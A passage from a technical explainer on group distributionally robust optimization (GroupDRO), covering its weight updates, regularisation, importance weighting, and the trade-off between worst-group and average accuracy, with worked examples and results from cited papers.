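The second step is called exponentiated gradient ascent. It raises the weighted loss by changing the weights, while the third step lowers it by changing the model.

In practice, training uses batches, so several weights can change at once. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta_q=1$. Multiplying each weight by the exponential of its group's loss gives $0.5e^{0.2}\approx0.611$ and $0.5e^{1.0}\approx1.359$. Dividing both by their sum, 1.970, gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.83 after a second update and 0.98 after five in total.

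Normally the losses do change, because the larger weight makes the model improve on the second group. Once both losses are equal, the weights stop changing, but they do not return to 0.5. Their ratio depends on all past differences in loss, so a group that has been hard to learn keeps its higher weight until another group does worse.

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found it unstable. The gradual update avoids sudden switches between groups and adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

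### A guarantee for convex losses

Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference between the worst-group loss after $T$ steps and the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters can achieve. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for $m$ groups,

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}.$$

The constants $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. The bound applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, and halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

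The factor $m$ makes the guarantee weak when there are many groups. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) shows that an algorithm that draws one example from every group at each step is guaranteed to reach a given accuracy with $1/m$ as many examples. This number of examples is close to the theoretical minimum.

A more serious limitation is that the proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, so that any straight line between two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for networks is experimental. Theory has progressed slowly. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, give what they describe as the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for a single neuron under group shifts and arbitrary label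 errors. The squared distance between the learned neuron's parameters and the best neuron's is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. Even this result requires assumptions about the input distribution.

### A perfect fit leaves nothing to correct

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet50 for the images and BERT for the sentences. Under standard settings, both were large enough to fit almost every training example. If the loss is near zero on every example, it is near zero on every group and mixture of groups, so the model is almost optimal for both ERM and GroupDRO. The gradients are then tiny, and since $\exp(0)=1$, the group weights also stop changing.

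Poor accuracy on the smallest group then comes from a generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. The network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise others like them. GroupDRO can't detect this because it uses only the training loss.

Regularisation, here meaning any technique that limits how closely a model fits its training data, brings the training losses back up. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a strong penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the size of the parameters, with $\lambda$ raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which cut the number of passes through the training data from 300 to 1 for Waterbirds, from 50 to 1 for CelebA and from 20 to 3 for MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

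| Dataset | Training | Average, ERM | Average, GroupDRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
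| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The effect is clearest on CelebA. Under standard training, ERM and GroupDRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a strong penalty, GroupDRO's rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell slightly.

Regularisation alone did not improve ERM's accuracy on the worst group, and on Waterbirds it made that accuracy much lower. When a model can't fit all the training data, minimising the average loss sacrifices accuracy on the group that contributes least to that average. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so GroupDRO kept most of its advantage on the test data.

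Some results fit this account less well. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO did 17 points better than ERM on the worst group under standard training, although both models fitted every training example. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, but that is true only of the other two datasets. On MultiNLI, penalties between 0.01 and 10 gave results similar to or worse than those with no penalty, and only early stopping helped.

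The gains also look larger when GroupDRO is compared with a regularised ERM model. On Waterbirds with early stopping, the difference in worst-group accuracy is 79 points, but anyone who cared about the worst group would choose a different ERM model. Compared with the best ERM model in the table for each dataset, GroupDRO with early stopping gained 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. It lost between one and four points of average accuracy compared with ERM under standard training, a loss that a later section examines.

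GroupDRO still outperformed ERM when the groups matched the shortcut only approximately. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, such as smiling and wearing glasses. Together with hair colour, these attributes define 64 groups. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM.

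### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss $\hat L_g$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

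Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root follows the usual form of bounds on generalisation error.

The best value for Waterbirds was $C=2$. This adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land, so the smaller group counts as worse until its training loss is 0.23 lower than the larger group's. The added term is constant for each group, so it changes the group weights but not the gradient of each group's loss. It therefore still has an effect only if training losses are above zero.

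With the adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting $C$ too high is harmful. At $C=4$, the small Waterbirds groups did better at the expense of large ones such as landbirds on land.

### Fixed weights instead of moving ones

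A simpler way to help small groups is importance weighting, which gives each example a fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared GroupDRO with a version of importance weighting that draws from every group equally often. In MultiNLI, this version uses each entailment with a negation about 44 times as often as each entailment without one. GroupDRO also draws from every group equally often and starts with equal group weights, so the only difference is that its group weights change during training.

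For this comparison, they searched over penalty strengths and chose when to stop training by worst-group validation accuracy. They also allowed GroupDRO to use group adjustments, but tried these with only one penalty strength per dataset.

| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, fixed weights | Average, GroupDRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, fixed weights | Worst group, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
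| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieved most of GroupDRO's gain. GroupDRO led them by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. These leads are uncertain, because the two methods' worst-group accuracies on these datasets have reported standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.8 points, which reflect only the number of test examples, not variation between training runs. GroupDRO's 12.9-point lead on MultiNLI is much clearer. Fixed weights did worse than ERM on both measures on that dataset, probably because they overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

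If the loss is convex, some fixed weighting always leads to the same solution as DRO, although finding it requires solving the DRO problem first. For other losses, such a weighting may not exist. In a simplified version of Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample, three models have the following losses on two groups:

| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
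| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

DRO selects the compromise, which has a weighted loss of 0.6 under any weighting. Under every weighting, at least one of models A and B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no fixed weighting selects the compromise. The equivalence between robust training and a weighted average, mentioned in the introduction, is therefore weaker for neural networks. Under suitable conditions, some weights make the gradient of the weighted loss zero at the DRO solution, but the solution need not minimise that loss.

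### Why the effect of weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already observed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that importance weights influence a network early in training. If the network can separate the training classes, this influence then diminishes with each pass through the data. Penalising the parameters restored some of the influence, as did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

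Zhai and colleagues, who had also developed DORO, extended the theory to weights that change during training. Their *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a step on the weighted loss. This includes GroupDRO and most other DRO methods.

A linear model with two parameters and one training example illustrates the main idea. Let the input be $(1,1)$ and the correct output 2, and let both parameters start at zero. With the squared loss, every gradient step is a multiple of the input, so the parameters can only move along the line through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The only point on that line that fits the example is $(1,1)$. The parameters $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ would fit it equally well, but training can't reach them. A larger weight on the example makes the steps longer but doesn't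 change the solution they reach.

With $n$ examples, the update is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)x_i.$$

Training always moves the parameters from their starting point by a linear combination of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that brings the training error to zero ends at the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues prove that the error goes to zero if each weight converges to a positive value and the learning rate is small enough.

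They illustrated this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

In classification with cross-entropy, by contrast, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the parameters keep growing. Their direction, however, converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Giving an example a weight of three is like including it three times, and since the copies lie at the same distance from the boundary, the maximum-margin classifier stays the same.

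Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They also show that a weak penalty makes little difference, because if a penalised model can still reach a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, while a coefficient of 10 led them to different parameters and kept the training loss above zero. A penalty thus has to worsen the training fit noticeably before the weights matter, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues.

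The theory describes linear or very wide networks after very long training. It matches the CelebA result, where GroupDRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy, but not the 17-point difference on Waterbirds. ResNet50 has finite width and was trained for a finite number of passes, so its training path may still have affected the result. The theorems also don't cover wide networks trained on cross-entropy without a penalty, since the linear approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit.

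### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the problem lies in the loss function and not in the size of the network. Let $z$ be the margin of an example, a number that grows as the network classifies it more confidently and correctly. For large $z$, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

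$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log w)},$$

so a weight of 10 has the same effect as subtracting about 2.3 from the margin. As margins grow into the hundreds, this difference becomes negligible. With a loss that falls like $1/z$, a weight of 10 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 10, and this remains important however large the margins become.

Wang and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with such a loss, the final direction does depend on the weights. They then analyse a case with two classes, one with $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other. Under suitable conditions, a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class makes the test error approach zero as the problem grows. The maximum-margin classifier's error stays at or above one eighth. The usual weight is $\tau$, but balancing the gradients of the two classes in this setting takes $\tau^3$.

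They also trained ResNet50 on 2% of CelebA, which included only 33 blond men, until it fitted every training image. On a test set with equal groups, their loss gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy when both used importance weights, and squaring the weights increased the difference. Combined with GroupDRO, their loss gave worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than another loss for imbalanced data, which adjusts the network's output scores. A better loss can thus replace some of the regularisation, although early stopping still improved results for both losses.

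### Early stopping and retraining the last layer

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain the benefit of early stopping. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, distinguished common digits from rare ones by step 150, and separated the two rare digits only at step 183. With importance weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

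In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix, a number that measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the training labels. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the singular values for distinctions between common classes are $\sqrt R$ times as large. With $R=10$, the model learns them about three times as fast. Suitable weights make the speeds roughly equal, but the model ends at the same solution with or without them. Stopping training early preserves their benefit. The analysis concerns rare classes, not rare groups within a class, so it doesn't directly explain how a network stops relying on a shortcut such as the background.

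Another option is to retrain only the last layer on new data. This layer has relatively few parameters, so it often can't fit all the data perfectly, and weights keep their effect. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) derive the weight that gives two classes equal error when the features follow Gaussian distributions and training uses the squared loss. If the rarer class has share $\pi$ and the layer has $\delta$ inputs per training example, the weight is

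$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. For $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, this ratio is 4, but the formula gives 7. As $\delta$ approaches $2\pi$, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight equalises the errors. Their experiments on CelebA images, with hair texture as the label, also required larger weights when there were fewer training examples.

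Hill and colleagues found that retraining tended to improve worst-group accuracy only when the new data was better balanced across groups than the original training set.

### Larger models and language models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that increasing a model's size well beyond the point of zero training error could raise the error on minority groups while lowering the average error. Discarding examples from the majority solved this, but giving the minority more weight, which leaves the model with the same data to fit, did not.

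However, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found no such harm under ERM in tests with several architectures, both pretrained and randomly initialised. Larger pretrained models consistently did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This is compatible with the theory of Zhai and colleagues, in which the final model depends on the training data and the starting point. Pretraining changes the starting point, so it can help even when reweighting the training examples can't.

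GroupDRO can also hurt the performance of a generative language model. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models to label nine main categories of communication in messages between patients and clinicians. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard GroupDRO lowered the three smaller models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.9 points on these categories. The researchers attribute this partly to noisy group losses in small batches and to weight shifting away from easier groups.

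Their modified version smooths each group's loss over time and increases the weight only of groups that remain difficult, without reducing the weight of the others. It improved the F1 score on the main categories for all four models. Stronger regularisation helped here too, lowering the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowing the gap between the best and worst from about 0.12 to 0.08.

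## Why protecting the worst group can lower average performance

On the face and sentence data, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by a few points. An example with two groups and a single prediction shows why such a drop occurs.

### One prediction for two groups

Suppose that 90% of the examples belong to group A, where the correct output is always 0, and 10% belong to group B, where it is always 1. The model predicts the same number $c$ for everyone, and its loss is the squared error:

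$$L_A=c^2,\qquad L_B=(1-c)^2.$$

The average loss, $0.9c^2+0.1(1-c)^2$, equals $0.09+(c-0.1)^2$, so ERM predicts $c=0.1$. DRO raises the prediction to $c=0.5$, where the two groups have equal losses.

| Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 (DRO) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

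Predictions between 0.1 and 0.5 form a Pareto frontier, a set of choices where neither the average loss nor the worst-group loss can be reduced without increasing the other. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the worst-group loss by 0.17 and raises the average loss by only 0.01, while moving from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the worst-group loss by 0.11 and raises the average loss by 0.07. The average loss rises so little in the first step because a smooth loss is nearly flat around its minimum. A designer who cares about both measures may therefore prefer a point between the two extremes.

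The average in the table also holds only if group B stays at 10%. If its share in deployment is $b$, the ERM prediction has an average loss of $0.01+0.8b$, while the DRO prediction always has 0.25. When $b$ is above 30%, DRO has the lower average loss as well.

### What experts can recover

Suppose expert A predicts 0 and expert B predicts 1. Together they eliminate the loss if the system knows each example's group. If the input contains no information about the group, the gate must give expert B the same weight $w$ every time. The combined prediction is then $(1-w)\cdot0+w\cdot1=w$, a single number again, so the frontier is the same as before. Choosing one expert at random with equal odds is worse than blending them equally, because each group's expected loss is 0.5, twice that of the blend.

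Partial information helps in proportion to its quality. Suppose the input carries a signal that indicates the right group 80% of the time. The best worst-case system predicts 0.2 when the signal points to A and 0.8 when it points to B, and each group's loss is

$$0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16.$$

Without the signal it was 0.25. The gap by which DRO's average loss exceeds ERM's also shrinks, from 0.16 without the signal to about 0.085 when both can use it.

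### Noise and excess loss

Now let the correct outputs in group B vary around 1 with variance 0.3. No prediction can remove this noise, so $L_B$ becomes $(1-c)^2+0.3$. ERM still picks 0.1, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change which $c$ minimizes the average. But the constant changes where the two losses are equal, so DRO now picks 0.65, which gives both groups a loss of 0.4225.

Compared with a prediction of 0.5, this lowers B's loss from 0.55 to 0.4225 and raises A's from 0.25 to 0.4225. A's loss rises because of noise in B that no model could have removed. If the noise variance were 1 or more, DRO would predict 1 and give A no weight.

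The excess loss, or regret, of a model on a group is its loss there minus the lowest loss achievable on that group. The lowest losses here are 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so the excess losses are $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, as they were before the noise. Minimising the larger one gives 0.5 again. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose this objective as an alternative to DRO:

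$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta')]\Big\}.$$

If $\mathcal Q$ contains all mixtures of the groups, checking each group is still enough. A single model can't do better on a mixture than the weighted average of the groups' separate best losses, so the excess loss on a mixture never exceeds the largest excess loss on a group.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the effect of noise with two candidate predictions, 0.3 and 0.6. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. DRO selects 0.6 because its largest squared loss is 0.26, slightly below the other candidate's 0.29. But noise accounts for 0.25 of each candidate's loss on the second distribution. Relative to the better candidate on each distribution, the largest excess loss is 0.21 for the prediction of 0.6 and 0.03 for the prediction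 of 0.3.

They also give a case in which regret makes the worse choice. With their small constant set to 0.01, three models have these losses:

| | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, which does 0.01 better than model 3 on the first distribution, even though model 3 does 0.50 better on the second. This happens because regret on the first distribution is measured against model 1, which is perfect there, perhaps through overfitting. Models 2 and 3 cannot match it, so their regret on that distribution determines the choice.

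The lowest achievable loss is also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to train a separate model on each group, but a small group gives a poor estimate. A large network might memorise the group's training examples, including their noise, and reach a loss near zero. Subtracting near-zero losses would make minimax regret almost the same as ordinary DRO, so the reference losses need to be measured on held-out data.

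Agarwal and Zhang assume that the loss is bounded and that no test distribution makes any example more than $M$ times as likely as in training. They prove that the learned model's largest regret across the test distributions then exceeds the best possible by at most order $M/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For the squared loss and a convex set of models, the bound improves to order $M/n$. Their algorithm repeatedly solves weighted ERM problems, and its running time grows as $n^2$.

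### Four causes of the cost

The basic cause is that the groups' best predictions conflict. In the original example, the best prediction for the same input is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Giving the model a more informative input can help, but making the model larger doesn't.

Unequal noise makes such a conflict lower DRO's average performance further, as the move from 0.5 to 0.65 shows, but noise alone does not make DRO worse than ERM. If the correct output averaged 0 in both groups, noise in B would raise B's loss, but ERM and DRO would both predict 0.

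Limited capacity can produce the same losses for a different reason. Suppose the input identifies the group but the model can only output a constant. The table above still applies, but one more parameter would let the model get both groups right. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) gives an example with a linear classifier for a majority and a minority group. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. At those rates, DRO lowers average accuracy whenever the majority makes up more than about 63% of the data.

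Regularisation deliberately imposes this kind of limit, so in the networks that Sagawa and colleagues regularised, reducing errors in one group meant accepting more errors in another.

Finally, the protected group may have few examples. Suppose B has ten training examples with the noise described above, so their mean has a variance of 0.03. ERM gives that mean a weight of 0.1, which adds $0.1^2\times0.03=0.0003$ to the expected loss. A method that weights the groups equally adds $0.5^2\times0.03=0.0075$, or 25 times as much, and this extra error raises the expected loss on both groups.

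Discarding training data to balance the groups lowers average accuracy further. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) compared two ways of balancing the groups in Waterbirds. One discarded about 95% of the training images to make all groups equally small, and the other kept every image but reweighted the groups. Worst-group accuracy was almost the same, at 86.5% with discarding and 86.1% with reweighting, but average accuracy was 87.3% with discarding and 95.1% with reweighting.

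Protecting the worst group does not have to lower average performance if a single model achieves the lowest possible loss on every group. Such a model minimises both the maximum group loss and every weighted average of the group losses, regardless of noise. This can happen when labels depend on inputs in the same way in every group, the inputs contain the relevant information, and the model is flexible enough to use it. Waterbirds is close to this case because the bird itself determines the label in every group. With standard training, GroupDRO improved worst-group performance on Waterbirds without lowering average performance.

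### When DRO equals training on rebalanced data

If group B had share $q$ in the training data, ERM would predict $q$. DRO's prediction of 0.5 is therefore what ERM would learn from data split equally between the groups, or from the original data with each B example counted nine times. With the noise, DRO's prediction of 0.65 corresponds to a B share of 65%, or to counting each B example about 16.7 times. The "balanced" dataset therefore depends on the loss and the noise as well as the group sizes.

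Słowik and Bottou prove a general version of this result. At a DRO solution, some weighted average of the gradients of the groups' losses must be zero. Otherwise, a small step would reduce every group's loss, including the largest, and the point would not be a solution. These weights define a mixture of the groups whose loss has zero gradient at that point. If the loss is convex, the point minimizes the mixture's loss, so DRO is exactly equivalent to ERM on that mixture.

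The equivalence can fail for non-convex losses, as the earlier counterexample with three models showed. Słowik and Bottou give a smooth counterexample with a single parameter $w$. The group losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny multiple of $w^2$ so that each has a minimum. The worst-group loss is lowest at $w=0$. The equal mixture of the two losses also has zero gradient there, but the point is a local maximum of the mixture, so ordinary training would move away from it and favour one group. Słowik and Bottou suspect that large networks mostly avoid this problem, because the loss along typical training paths is nearly flat in most directions and curves upwards in the rest. They acknowledge that this needs more evidence.

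They also consider DRO with a calibration constant $r_g$ for each group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \{L_g(\theta)-r_g\}.$$

Setting $r_g$ to the lowest achievable loss for each group gives minimax regret over the groups. Other constants can make very different models optimal. With $r_A=0.01$ and $r_B=0.81$, the solution in the original example is 0.1, the ERM prediction. More generally, any local minimum of a weighted average loss is also a local solution of calibrated DRO if the constants equal the group losses at that point. The designer therefore has to choose the constants by judging which differences between groups are acceptable, because they can't be derived mathematically.

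Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend finding the best performance on each group in isolation before using DRO. If that performance is unacceptable for some group, the designer should look for better data or a better model. Otherwise DRO may lower performance on every group to the level of the hardest one, with only a small gain on that group. This step also addresses a weakness of excess loss, which subtracts the lowest achievable loss as if it were unavoidable, although that loss may be due to a bad camera or a model that is too simple.

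### The cost in training examples

Protecting several groups can also require more data. Multi-distribution learning studies how much data a learner needs when it can draw examples from each of $k$ distributions. The goal is to find a model whose largest expected loss across these distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest that any single model can achieve.

A simple approach draws equally many examples from every distribution and needs about $k$ times as many as learning one. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that choosing where to sample during training can avoid this multiplication. For a finite set $\mathcal H$ of models and a failure probability $\delta$, the number of examples needed is of order

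$$\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+k\log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Learning one distribution takes about $\log|\mathcal H|/\varepsilon^2$, so the other distributions add to the total instead of multiplying it.

The algorithm treats learning as a game between two players. One chooses models to reduce the loss, while the other puts more weight on distributions with high loss, much as GroupDRO does. At each step, the first player needs one new example, drawn from the mixture of distributions defined by these weights. The second player needs an example from every distribution but can reuse those examples in later steps, which reduces the total number the algorithm needs.

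For infinite sets of classifiers, theorists replace $\log|\mathcal H|$ with the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reached nearly the same bound. Zhang and colleagues' result applies to a predictor that chooses at random among several models. They also show that some problems require about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples if the learner must return one fixed model from the original set, which is about as many as learning each distribution separately.

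Learning several distributions can take many examples even when their best predictions never conflict. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) assumes that one classifier is the best possible on every distribution and that a limited share of labels is wrong. It also allows the learner to return a different classifier for each distribution. Checking the result is still difficult because distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of $25\%+\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and the learner has to do this for every distribution unless it learns each one separately.

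The table compares these results for $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios are informative. The two rows with label noise give lower bounds.

| Problem | Order of examples needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, no assumption about labels | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million |
| Ten distributions, random choice among models | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 10.1 million |
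| Ten distributions, one fixed model, hardest cases | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |
| Shared perfect classifier | $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ | 101,000 |
| Shared best classifier, noisy labels | $d/\varepsilon+k\min(1/\varepsilon^2,\,d/\varepsilon)$ | 200,000 |
| Same, matching each distribution's own unknown best error | adds $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ | 232,000 |

The last row concerns excess loss. A learner that must match each distribution's best error, without knowing that error, needs additional data for every distribution.

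These savings require a source of new examples. A hospital network may be able to collect more scans from the site where its model does worst, but this is impossible with a fixed dataset such as Waterbirds. Collecting in a few rounds may be enough. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs close to the minimum of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples and about $\sqrt k$ rounds. When a perfect classifier exists, the number of examples needed with $r$ rounds is roughly $dk^{\Theta(1/r)}/\varepsilon$. The exponent shrinks as $r$ grows, so even a second or third round can help.

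Limited data also make the frontier uncertain. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) bound how far a designer may end up from a chosen point on the frontier, and show that the resulting losses can differ between groups. They also derive the best way to divide a sampling budget between groups.

### Measured frontiers

Most papers report one average and one worst-group accuracy per method, which is a single point on the trade-off curve between the two. Seo and Han traced these curves by multiplying a trained classifier's score for each class by an adjustable factor before picking the highest. Raising the factor for "blond" on CelebA makes the model label more people blond, so it correctly labels more blond men but misclassifies more dark-haired people. The network doesn't change, and searching over factors takes seconds.

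The paper summarises each curve by its robust coverage, the area under the frontier of worst-group against average accuracy. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over three runs. "Scaled" means that the scaling factors were chosen to maximise worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. FMoW is a dataset of satellite images from the WILDS benchmark.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, ERM scaled | Worst group, GroupDRO | Worst group, GroupDRO scaled | Coverage, ERM | Coverage, GroupDRO |
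|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 76.1 | 83.4 |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 57.2 | 60.6 |
| FMoW | 34.5 | 35.7 | 33.7 | 36.0 | 32.9 | 30.8 |

On CelebA, most of the 54-point gap between ERM and GroupDRO arose because the two methods were at different points on similar frontiers. GroupDRO's remaining advantage in coverage was about four points. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO improved the frontier itself by more. Scaling helped ERM less there, probably because raising the score for waterbirds soon lowers accuracy on landbirds on water. On CivilComments, the difference was smaller than the variation between ERM runs, and on FMoW, GroupDRO's frontier was slightly worse than ERM's.

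A method can have higher worst-group accuracy than another and still have a worse frontier between worst-group and average accuracy. On CelebA, the retraining method Just Train Twice had an unscaled worst-group accuracy of 75.1%, more than double ERM's, but its coverage was 77.3%, below ERM's 83.0%.

Seo and Han also divided inputs into 20 clusters by their features and chose separate factors for each cluster. This raised ERM's coverage on Waterbirds from 76.1% to 83.4%, the same as GroupDRO with one set of factors. Like the 80% signal in the example, cluster membership gives the system information about the kind of input. The method needs enough labelled validation data. Using only 1% of the CelebA validation set instead of all of it reduced worst-group accuracy under cluster scaling from 88.7% to 60.4%.

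Fairness researchers often plot accuracy against the gap between groups. *FAST-CAD* (2025) trained a stroke-diagnosis model with GroupDRO and tried six values of a weight that trades overall performance against fairness. At the preferred value of 0.1, the overall AUC was 92.5%, and the largest difference among 12 subgroups was 3.1%. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients with a stroke above those without. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) traces a frontier by trying a grid of decision thresholds for each group and discarding every combination that another beats on both measures. This method requires knowing the group when making the decision.

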